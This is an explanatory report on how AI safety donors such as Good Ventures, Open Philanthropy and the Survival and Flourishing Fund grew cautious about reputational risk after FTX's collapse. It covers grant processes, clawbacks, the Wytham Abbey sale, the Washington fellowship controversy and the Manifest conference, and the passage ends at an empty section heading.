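# Reputational risk aversion among AI safety donors after the FTX collapse

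## The main donors and what they mean by reputational risk

In philanthropy, reputational risk aversion is a donor's unwillingness to fund work they consider worthwhile because being associated with it could damage their reputation. It matters a good deal in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, because a handful of wealthy people fund most of the field's nonprofit work. If one of them grows cautious, grantees have few other funders to turn to. Several of these donors came to the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and time. EA drew hostile attention after November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX failed and the movement lost one of its largest sources of money.

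### Who pays

The largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. They started it in 2011 to give away the vast majority of their wealth. They have given more than $5 billion so far, they write in *Our Story*, and far more of it has gone to global health than to AI. Unusually for a foundation of its size, Good Ventures has no full-time staff and takes no unsolicited requests. In 2023 it paid out $575 million in grants recommended by Open Philanthropy and about $4 million in other areas that interested it.

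Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, does the work that a foundation's own staff would normally do, researching causes, finding grantees and advising donors, mainly Good Ventures but increasingly others, on which grants to make. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

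For most of 2022, FTX's founders financed a second donor of similar ambition, the FTX Future Fund. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. It ended in November, when FTX collapsed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is smaller and has lasted. Most of the money it distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The rounds listed in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total about $2 million for 2019, $19 million for 2021, $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. The 2025 round came to about $35 million.

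Three other funders come up later in this report. Longview Philanthropy, like Coefficient Giving, mainly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit concerned with AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems. The Long-Term Future Fund gives roughly $3 million a year in grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving money, has estimates for the larger funders. These include a newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

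| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

These figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organization's own figure, which covers a slightly different set of grants. Still, it is clear enough that Coefficient Giving moved about three-quarters of the money in 2025 and should move a little over half in 2026.

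### How a grant gets paid

Good Ventures grants usually start without an application. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a Coefficient Giving employee (the "investigator") usually finds a promising person or organization, has a first conversation with them, and writes a short note for senior colleagues. People who answer one of the occasional open calls may skip this step. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, or four to six if it is complicated, and the candidate spends around 20 hours on it.

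A longer write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and the senior leadership. They often decide within two weeks whether to approve the grant "conditionally", which is the main decision in the process. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had loosened this step, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

No one has legally agreed to pay yet, though. Coefficient Giving next sends a formal recommendation to an entity that holds money, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, an outside charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or Coefficient Giving's own grantmaking arm. The entity runs legal checks, approves the grant and transfers the funds. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 76 for a foreign university. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation, so a donor can stop funding a grantee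 without cancelling a grant.

More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and grantees asked for most of the exceptions. This rate doesn't count work that was rejected early and informally, because staff who know that Good Ventures will not pay for a certain kind of work have little reason to spend three months investigating an example of it. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the donors go along with whatever their advisers want.

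The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) decides its grants differently. In 2025, twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, each entered into software how much good they thought successive amounts of money would do at each applicant. Tallinn entered how much he wanted to defer to each Recommender. The software combined the two sets of numbers, and he could then adjust the results. An applicant can therefore do well with a few enthusiastic Recommenders even if many others are sceptical. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports a large split over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations. The six Recommenders on the main track recommended $46,000 for it, and the three on a track devoted to freedom recommended $1.56 million. It got the sum of the two, mostly as a pledge to match other people's donations.

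### Why "Open Philanthropy funds X" misleads

For years, people in the field said that Open Philanthropy "funds" or "defunded" an organization, but the company that employs most of its staff generally pays no grants. It advises the donor, Good Ventures. The distinction mattered little while the two wanted more or less the same things, as they did for a long time. In late 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, argued that the phrase had once been fair shorthand because Good Ventures almost never rejected a recommendation. He thought it was no longer fair after Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work that June. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, agreed that people should drop the phrase and said his team was trying to.

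It can be unclear whether Open Philanthropy's staff or Good Ventures rejected a proposal. Staff may turn a proposal down because they think it is weak, or they may think it is strong but look for another funder because they know Good Ventures does not want it. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy made the related point that its money increasingly came from donors with their own preferences and limits, and that it could not treat one donor's dollars as a substitute for another's.

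The separation is only partial, however, because the couple are Coefficient Giving's main client and also help govern it. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs its grantmakers, and Moskovitz is a member, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Coefficient Giving calls itself "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures in *Who We Are*.

### The dispute over 95 percent

In the same exchange, Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much it matters what Good Ventures will not fund. The exchange began when Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants. He said that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. Habryka thought this made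 funding seem more plentiful than it was. He wrote that Good Ventures accounted for 95 percent or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced.

Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, and untrue of his own AI policy team in particular. Habryka then narrowed the claim, offering to bet that Good Ventures had made over 90 percent of the grants in 2024, excluding money that other donors would have given anyway. He made an exception for AI policy, where he said he knew much less about the funding and could imagine a substantially lower share.

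Muehlhauser offered a counterexample, apparently the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which pools several donors' money to fight lead poisoning. Habryka gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for the fund, subtracted Good Ventures' own contribution, and arrived at about $10 million a year, which is less than 2 percent of the roughly $600 million that Good Ventures gave annually on Open Philanthropy's advice.

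Later figures support Muehlhauser if we simply count dollars. Open Philanthropy reported that other donors supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024, leaving 85 percent from Good Ventures. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts other donors at over $200 million out of more than $1 billion, or about a fifth. But the 2024 figure probably overstates how fast other donors' share was growing. The lead fund raised $104 million to spend over four years, and Open Philanthropy seems to have counted all of it in 2024, since its total from other donors that year was just "more than $100 million", according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Habryka's discount for money that would have come anyway is also reasonable, though nobody outside can calculate it. So 95 percent was too high for Good Ventures' share of all the dollars, but may have been close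 to its share of the dollars that depended on Open Philanthropy's advice.

Neither number covers AI safety alone, and the public record doesn't help much because Open Philanthropy's grants database generally left out other donors' grants. Both men also had a stake in the matter, since Muehlhauser was defending his employer and Open Philanthropy had cut part of its support for Lightcone.

Muehlhauser wrote that the other donors decline most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, though the recommendations together often do get the grantee funded. Habryka guessed that most of the proposals Good Ventures would not take went unfunded, but admitted that he could be wrong about the rate. Either way, an organization that Good Ventures avoids has to persuade people with narrower tastes and smaller budgets, which probably matters more to a grantee than the exact percentage.

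### When a refusal counts as reputational

Reputational risk is the chance that a grant makes others think worse of the donor, or of the cause the donor supports. Every donor weighs it to some extent. A refusal shows reputational risk aversion only if the donor thought the grant was otherwise worthwhile and turned it down because of the expected harm from being associated with it.

A donor shows reputational risk aversion when it turns down a project it would otherwise fund because it fears damage to its own reputation or its field's. In a hypothetical case, a small nonprofit asks for $400,000 to make a documentary about the dangers of AI, and the director plans to film employees of AI companies with a hidden camera. The donor's advisers think the film would reach millions of people and do more good than most of what the donor funds. The donor still says no, because it expects newspapers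 to print its name beside the words "hidden camera", or expects politicians to stop meeting with anyone who works on AI safety.

The same donor could turn down the same film on other grounds. It might doubt that anyone will watch, or think that other projects would do more with $400,000. That is a disagreement on merit, which better evidence might change but secrecy would not. The donor might also believe that secretly filming people is wrong, in which case it would refuse even if it were certain that the camera would never be discovered and that the film would succeed. It might have nobody who knows about documentaries, and no time to learn. Good Ventures gave a reason of this sort for its 2024 withdrawal, writing that each new line of work takes its leaders "significant time and energy". Or the donor might have spent its budget for the year.

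In practice, these reasons for refusing a grant overlap. Merit and money are hard to separate because Coefficient Giving measures proposals against a cost-effectiveness bar that depends on how much it has to spend, so a good film can fall below the bar in a year when there is less money. Attention and reputation overlap too, since both can involve a donor's time. The hours spent learning about documentaries fall under limited attention, but the hours spent answering angry letters about the hidden camera result from being associated with the film. Donors often group all such burdens as "non-financial costs", which also include stress, political influence and the duty to defend a grant, so a donor who cites these costs may or may not be talking about reputation.

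It also matters whose reputation is at stake. A donor worried only about its own reputation should be happy for someone else to pay for the film, but one worried about the field's reputation has less reason to be, since the film will embarrass the field whoever pays for it.

Outsiders rarely learn which of these grounds applied. Muehlhauser warned that they can't infer the reason from a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had come across were wrong. The warning is sound, though he had an interest in giving it. A string of refusals to controversial groups is equally consistent with reputational caution and with a low opinion of those groups' work. Better evidence would be a donor's own statement that it valued work it declined to fund, or a change in its answer when the publicity changed but the work did not.

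## The FTX collapse and the first cutbacks, November 2022 to 2023

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and chief executive, who spoke openly about his plans to give away a vast fortune. At its launch in February 2022, the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion (Fortune, 2022).

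### What the Future Fund promised and paid

By June 2022, the fund had made 262 grants and investments totaling $132 million, according to its own figures. A Reuters story summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) gives the same totals but describes the money as "spent", although the fund had promised a lot of it without yet paying it out. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites an unnamed person familiar with the fund, who said after the collapse that grantees would never receive some $90 million of what they had been promised. The fund had committed about $160 million by September, so perhaps half of the promised money never arrived, depending on how much more the fund promised in its last two months.

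AI projects accounted for only about $20 million of the June total, in 76 grants. The largest was apparently the $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building AI tools for reasoning, which *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* lists among FTX's gifts. Most of the others were small. Sixty of the 76 grants came through "regrantors". The fund had given more than 100 of these people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars for projects they knew about. It usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours, whereas Open Philanthropy took months to review a typical grant. The fund's failure therefore hurt many individuals and young projects in AI safety, rather than a few big institutions.

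The fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that many commitments would probably go unpaid, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money. One of the five signatories was Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, so the movement could not easily distance itself from the fund.

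Grantees still waiting for money had to find it elsewhere, and those who had already received it didn't know whether they could keep it. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on vaccines and pandemic preparedness, had received $350,000 in August and told reporters it had no immediate plans to spend it. In April 2023, some researchers were trying to return their grants before anyone could order them to, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

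### The pause at Open Philanthropy

Within days of the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced a pause on most new "longtermist" commitments. The organization used that word for work meant to protect the long-run future, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month. In the meantime, staff would honor existing commitments, protect core grantees from damaging disruptions, and make some urgent grants that seemed very likely to be good enough.

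He gave three reasons. Former FTX grantees would now seek funding from Open Philanthropy, so it would receive more proposals and have to fund a smaller share of them. Good Ventures had less money than a year earlier, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. Both the field and Open Philanthropy's spending on it were also growing. He wrote about the scandal too, saying that good causes could not justify fraud and that the money Open Philanthropy directed had no exposure to FTX, but he did not connect this to the pause or give reputation as a reason for it.

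Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should spend more. One pointed out that the people, project ideas and vetting behind FTX's grants all still existed, so a dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. This reader suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, and funding those. Another replied that FTX's approval didn't make a project worth funding, and preferred three-month exit grants that would let people move on. Both accepted that the standard for new grants should probably rise.

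Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked in its longtermist areas and had been left without funding. The form was short, and applicants could attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund. Staff planned to judge them by the same standard as other applicants, while giving some weight to the benefits of stability, and warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction. People who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors could also apply.

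The total cost of this effort is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for individuals who needed to change careers, but it records grants to organizations on other pages. In a comment on a March 2024 Open Philanthropy report, one researcher said the funder had paid his salary for a fixed period after an FTX grant fell through. Another funder had given him a smaller sum in the meantime, so Open Philanthropy paid only the difference, which he thought was reasonable.

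An organization that asked to remain anonymous was less happy with a similar deduction. It said it had received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund while negotiating with Open Philanthropy, which then subtracted the whole amount from its own grant. If this account is right, the smaller funder's money added nothing to the organization's total funding and freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend on something else.

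### How Open Philanthropy set a stricter bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year. On January 30, 2023, Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy had chosen its new funding bar. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and some made by FTX-linked funders. To compare two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one, using rough impact estimates and intuition to decide. They sometimes split a grant into parts, because an organization's first $1 million may achieve much more than its second.

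Staff then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years, assuming that longtermist work would get 30 to 50 percent of all available money. They divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, as well as tier 5 grants under certain conditions, for instance if a grant took little time to investigate and Open Philanthropy could easily stop funding it later.

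About 40 percent of the money Open Philanthropy granted over those 18 months went to grants that would have ranked in tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent of the money would have qualified under the new rules.

He added that this didn't make them bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. The cutback therefore meant that any given project was less likely to get money.

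Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy". He wrote that staff would ideally estimate how much good each dollar does in every present and future grant, but that he had seen several attempts and didn't trust the results enough to act on them. He declined to say which grants fell into which tier. Several grantees, including Lightcone and the research group Rethink Priorities, offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their tiers.

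Without the list, outsiders can't check whether controversial grantees ranked lower than their work deserved. The ranking method allowed such downgrading, because a grantmaker choosing between two equally useful projects could reject the one that might embarrass the donor without mentioning reputation.

### What Meta's share price and FTX each contributed

The fall in Meta's share price reduced the money for AI safety by making Good Ventures poorer. FTX's failure reduced it further by removing a second large donor, which left that donor's grantees looking for a new one, but it took nothing from Good Ventures.

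Most of Good Ventures' loss came before FTX failed. The assets available to Open Philanthropy shrank by about 40 percent between the end of 2021 and the middle of 2022 (Open Philanthropy, 2022), and by almost half over the full year, according to the annual review it published in 2023. Alexander Berger, who became sole chief executive in 2023, later attributed much of the volatility, "but by no means all" of it, to Meta's shares.

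In mid-2022, Open Philanthropy responded to market losses by raising its bar for global health funding, and gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. It raised the bar for AI safety and its other longtermist work only after FTX failed. This order suggests that FTX triggered the pause, while the market losses limited how much of the gap Good Ventures could fill. Karnofsky didn't estimate how much each contributed to the new bar.

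The shortage had eased by March 2024, when Berger wrote in a progress report for Open Philanthropy that the assets had regained about half of what they had lost. He planned to roughly double spending on global catastrophic risks, the new name for the longtermist portfolio, over the next few years if staff could find good enough grants. But he kept the stricter bar, partly to avoid "the rashness and profligacy" of some giving in the FTX era.

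### Clawbacks

Grantees who had been paid also faced a legal problem. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects the company's remaining assets to repay its creditors. The estate can also demand the return of money the company gave away before it failed, which is called a clawback. Under US bankruptcy law, the estate can generally recover gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was insolvent at the time or made the gifts to defraud its creditors.

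A charity may have to return a donation even if it did nothing wrong. Bankman-Fried's donations had in effect come from FTX customers' money, and the law favors those customers over the charities. Having spent the money on good works is not a reliable defense. A 1998 law protects some charitable donations, but only those from individuals, and not when the donor meant to defraud creditors.

A small nonprofit could owe money it had already spent. Open Philanthropy didn't offer to cover such claims. A guarantee might have backfired anyway, because an estate has more reason to sue a poor organization if a billionaire's foundation has agreed to pay.

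The largest settlement in EA involved Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many of the movement's best-known projects. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the two had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka later calculated in *Habryka's quick takes* that the American charity paid about $22.5 million and the British one about $4.2 million. The money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use, so that new donors could be sure they weren't paying for the settlement.

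In October 2023, FTX's new management also asked the bankruptcy court to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, for records of at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments dated from May to September 2022, and the center had refused FTX's earlier request, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. A subpoena only compels someone to hand over information, but an estate often seeks one before it demands repayment.

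Lightcone had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. In 2023 Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Habryka then offered the estate around $700,000, most of what Lightcone had. The estate rejected this without a counter-offer. It sued in May 2024, as the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows. The Center for Applied Rationality was Lightcone's legal parent. The estate also wanted a $1 million deposit that FTX had made for a property purchase, which Habryka said Lightcone had never owned.

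The estate had until November 2024 to bring new suits. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees it had not sued by then should be safe unless they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. Until the deadline, any organization that had taken FTX money had good reason to keep cash in reserve and say little in public.

### How much reputation mattered this early

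The shortage of money is enough to explain the pause and the stricter bar. Legal risk explains why grantees held on to unspent money, why Effective Ventures paid, and probably much of what Effective Ventures did next. It began checking donors more rigorously and decided to turn its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the career adviser 80,000 Hours, into independent organizations. Its leaders said the previous year's events had made the drawbacks of centralization more obvious. One is that a legal claim against a shared charity can threaten every project inside it.

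The effect of being associated with a fraud is harder to trace. Before the collapse, Our World in Data had turned down $7.5 million from the Future Fund and the research organization MITRE had turned down $485,000, but neither told Bloomberg News why. After the collapse, some grantees didn't want to pay their staff with money that might prove to be stolen, and Open Philanthropy encouraged them to apply for replacement funding. Their reluctance may have come from fear of embarrassment or from conscience.

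Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews, the lawyers found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. The charity kept the details private and acknowledged that there were concerns besides knowledge of a crime. Habryka had described one in a comment on the letter from Beckstead and colleagues. He wrote that almost everyone he spoke to in EA's leadership circles had advised him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, although none of them expected fraud on this scale. He took the money anyway, partly because he thought it would leave other donors with more to spend elsewhere. Stories like this were awkward for the whole movement, regardless of the investigation's findings.

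Open Philanthropy showed little sign of avoiding organizations because of their links to FTX. It invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply for funding, and in March 2024, five months after FTX sought the subpoena, it publicly praised the Center for AI Safety as one of its grantees.

The best early evidence of reputational caution concerns Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that Effective Ventures had bought with an Open Philanthropy grant. The purchase had looked more reasonable while FTX was promising huge sums. After the collapse it fell below the new funding bar, and Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell. Berger regretted failing to see that people would mock the abbey as an "effective altruist castle", which harmed many people who had nothing to do with it. He didn't much mind that the grant now looked like poor value, because he thought a donor who expects plenty of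 money should make some grants that seem too generous when half of it disappears.

In the same report for Open Philanthropy, Berger wrote that he now wanted a higher bar for anything that might look profligate or irresponsible and so hurt the wider community. He also worried that fear of reputational harm could stop an organization from making decisions, and he still wanted to make big bets that might fail embarrassingly. His concern was mainly for the field, because he had judged at the time that the abbey posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. But the donors had their own reputations to consider, and Moskovitz later said that outsiders saw him as sharing Bankman-Fried's worldview. Moskovitz and Tuna were also becoming more involved, and Berger told readers to expect their views to shape some decisions that staff had recently been making alone.

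## Press scrutiny of effective altruist money, 2023 to mid-2024

After FTX failed, reporters looked more closely at the rest of EA's money and what it paid for. Between March 2023 and June 2024 they wrote about EA leaders' early dealings with Bankman-Fried, Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, and the speakers at a conference in Berkeley. Wytham Abbey, the Oxford event venue, drew mockery for much of this time. It is the only one of these cases in which a donor's employee has described in detail how bad publicity affected a funding decision.

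### What EA leaders knew about Bankman-Fried

In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that his colleagues had begun warning EA leaders about him in 2018. He was then running Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm he had co-founded and staffed largely with effective altruists. Some colleagues thought he lied, kept poor accounts and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. In April 2018, four executives offered him a buyout if he resigned as chief executive. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

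Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's other co-founder, and several colleagues took their concerns to Will MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund. In an email TIME's reporter saw, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". In 2022 MacAskill was still vouching for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, and the Future Fund gave about $33 million that year to organizations connected to MacAskill.

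Alameda's first funding had also come from EA donors. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. The story therefore involved both main AI safety funders that survived FTX's collapse: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy, through Karnofsky.

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky didn't respond. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* had already outlined the story within days of FTX's bankruptcy. One former Alameda employee replied to TIME in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, noting that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda. That is fair, and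 TIME's sources agreed that they had not foreseen a fraud of this size. But TIME's main charge was that leaders had ignored evidence about Bankman-Fried's character, and the Mintz investigation's finding about the fraud doesn't address that charge.

No donor publicly linked a later funding decision to the article. It was about how EA's leaders had vetted a donor, so Good Ventures had no obvious grant to cut in response.

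### Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a listed manor house, in April 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling £17,324,697, or about $23 million, to buy, renovate and run it, according to Good Ventures. Critics thought the purchase hypocritical and self-serving for a movement devoted to helping others. Defenders of the purchase replied that a permanent venue would save the cost and trouble of hiring one for every workshop and retreat.

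Open Philanthropy had planned from the beginning for Effective Ventures to sell the house if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, and to use the proceeds for its own running costs. In early 2024 Open Philanthropy asked for the sale, and Effective Ventures closed the venue at the end of April.

Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, later explained his recommendation. He first compared the venue's running costs with what Open Philanthropy would be willing to pay for the benefits of its events. The venue would have comfortably met the funding bar that applied before November 2022, but it clearly failed to meet the new one. He then considered whether it was likely to improve, which was a closer call. Publicity counted against it on this question, mainly because some organizations might not want to hold events at a place with that reputation. Finally, he considered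 whether Effective Ventures should keep the venue even without Open Philanthropy's support, and concluded that the money tied up in it would do more good elsewhere.

Daniel ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations but not his top three. It mattered less than the venue's record and ordinary limitations such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. He guessed, though, that if the numbers had been good, he would have treated the wider damage to EA's image as a moderately strong reason not to fund the house.

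He also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, and possibly Tuna and Moskovitz themselves, to examine a recommendation to continue more closely than usual and to be more likely to reject it. This probably affected how much time he spent looking for unlikely ways to save the project, so the founders may have influenced the evaluation without taking part in it.

Habryka, whose organization runs a similar venue in Berkeley, doubted that cost-effectiveness had driven the decision. He predicted the house would either sit unused for a long time or sell at a very large discount. He also said Open Philanthropy staff had told him they now gave much more weight to how grants looked.

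The sale took until November 2025 and brought in £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). That is about a third of the grants, though part of the grant money had paid for renovation and running costs. The price supports Habryka's practical objection but is little evidence of why Open Philanthropy wanted the sale. The headline suggests that the association with FTX persisted after the sale, even though Civil Society noted that the money for the house had not come from crypto.

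Berger (2024) wrote in his annual letter of March 27, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, that he had "personally made a mistake" by not objecting to the original grant. He was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy approved it, but had thought it wasn't his place to intervene.

### AI fellows in Washington

On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that it had "effectively created" in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for a first group of fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation for then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or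 biosecurity. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

Critics made two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to human extinction and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Both companies might benefit if Congress required licenses for advanced AI, a rule Raji thought would entrench the leading firms.

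Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, responded that the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most, a claim many experts disputed. Moskovitz said he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

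The ties between Open Philanthropy, the fellows and the AI companies were real, but it was less clear that anyone had used them to change a bill. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect a particular worldview. Congressional offices that replied to Bordelon mostly stressed that members or senior staff directed the work.

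Four days after the story appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon went on to write a series about Open Philanthropy and EA, which a LessWrong contributor collected in *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*. As late as 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered Horizon's first grant.

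Neither Open Philanthropy nor its founders publicly tied a funding cut to this coverage. In his March letter, Berger welcomed "hard questions" about Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy and wrote that he wanted more funders to join the field. He answered the charge of undue influence by pointing to disagreements among the grantees. For example, Open Philanthropy had funded one group that found AI language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens and another that found no increase in the risk of a biological attack. He also credited Open Philanthropy's early grants with preparing experts for the policy debate, and planned to spend more on catastrophic risks.

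A month after Politico's story, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many commentators blamed EA because two of the directors who removed him had ties to the movement. One of them, Helen Toner, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. In his letter, Berger discussed the press's interest in Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy but didn't mention the episode.

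### The Manifest conference

The last story concerned Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. It took place in June 2024 at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue run by Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. On June 16, the Guardian published an article about it under a headline beginning *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*. The group was Lightcone, which Bankman-Fried's bankrupt company was already suing to get its money back. The article linked Lighthaven's events to people associated with eugenics and with "human biodiversity", a label for claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence.

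In reply, someone from Lighthaven wrote on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it generally rented the space to anyone who paid enough. Manifest had made money for the venue even after accounting for staff time. One of the festival's organizers conceded in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024) that they had invited "a handful of controversial speakers", but noted that attendees gave an average of 9 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend the festival to a friend. An attendee who thought the article was flawed still agreed with its central point, writing in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* that the event had "platformed a lot of problematic people".

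Readers also argued about whether EA donors had any responsibility for the speakers. One thought that EA funders had not paid for Manifest and noted that Manifold, the company behind it, was not an EA organization. Another replied that EA money had certainly backed Lighthaven. Both claims can be true, and a foundation that helps pay for a venue can be drawn into arguments about speakers it did not choose.

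The Guardian's article can't have caused Good Ventures to withdraw from several kinds of work. The date on the Good Ventures announcement shows that Berger shared the news on June 14, two days before the article appeared. The conference took place the weekend before the announcement, which left little time for it to prompt such a broad decision. The conference may have strengthened a view Moskovitz already held, since he soon made clear that he objected to paying for platforms of this kind.

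Lightcone's trouble with Open Philanthropy had started earlier. Habryka wrote in the comments on the Good Ventures announcement that he had asked for money about 14 months before, in roughly the spring of 2023. After six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him that it would fund only LessWrong. The projects it refused included Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help donors other than Tallinn give money away. Habryka's impression then was that the grantmakers thought this work was a waste of time and money. If he was right, they were judging the work on its merits.

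### Tuna and Moskovitz take a closer interest

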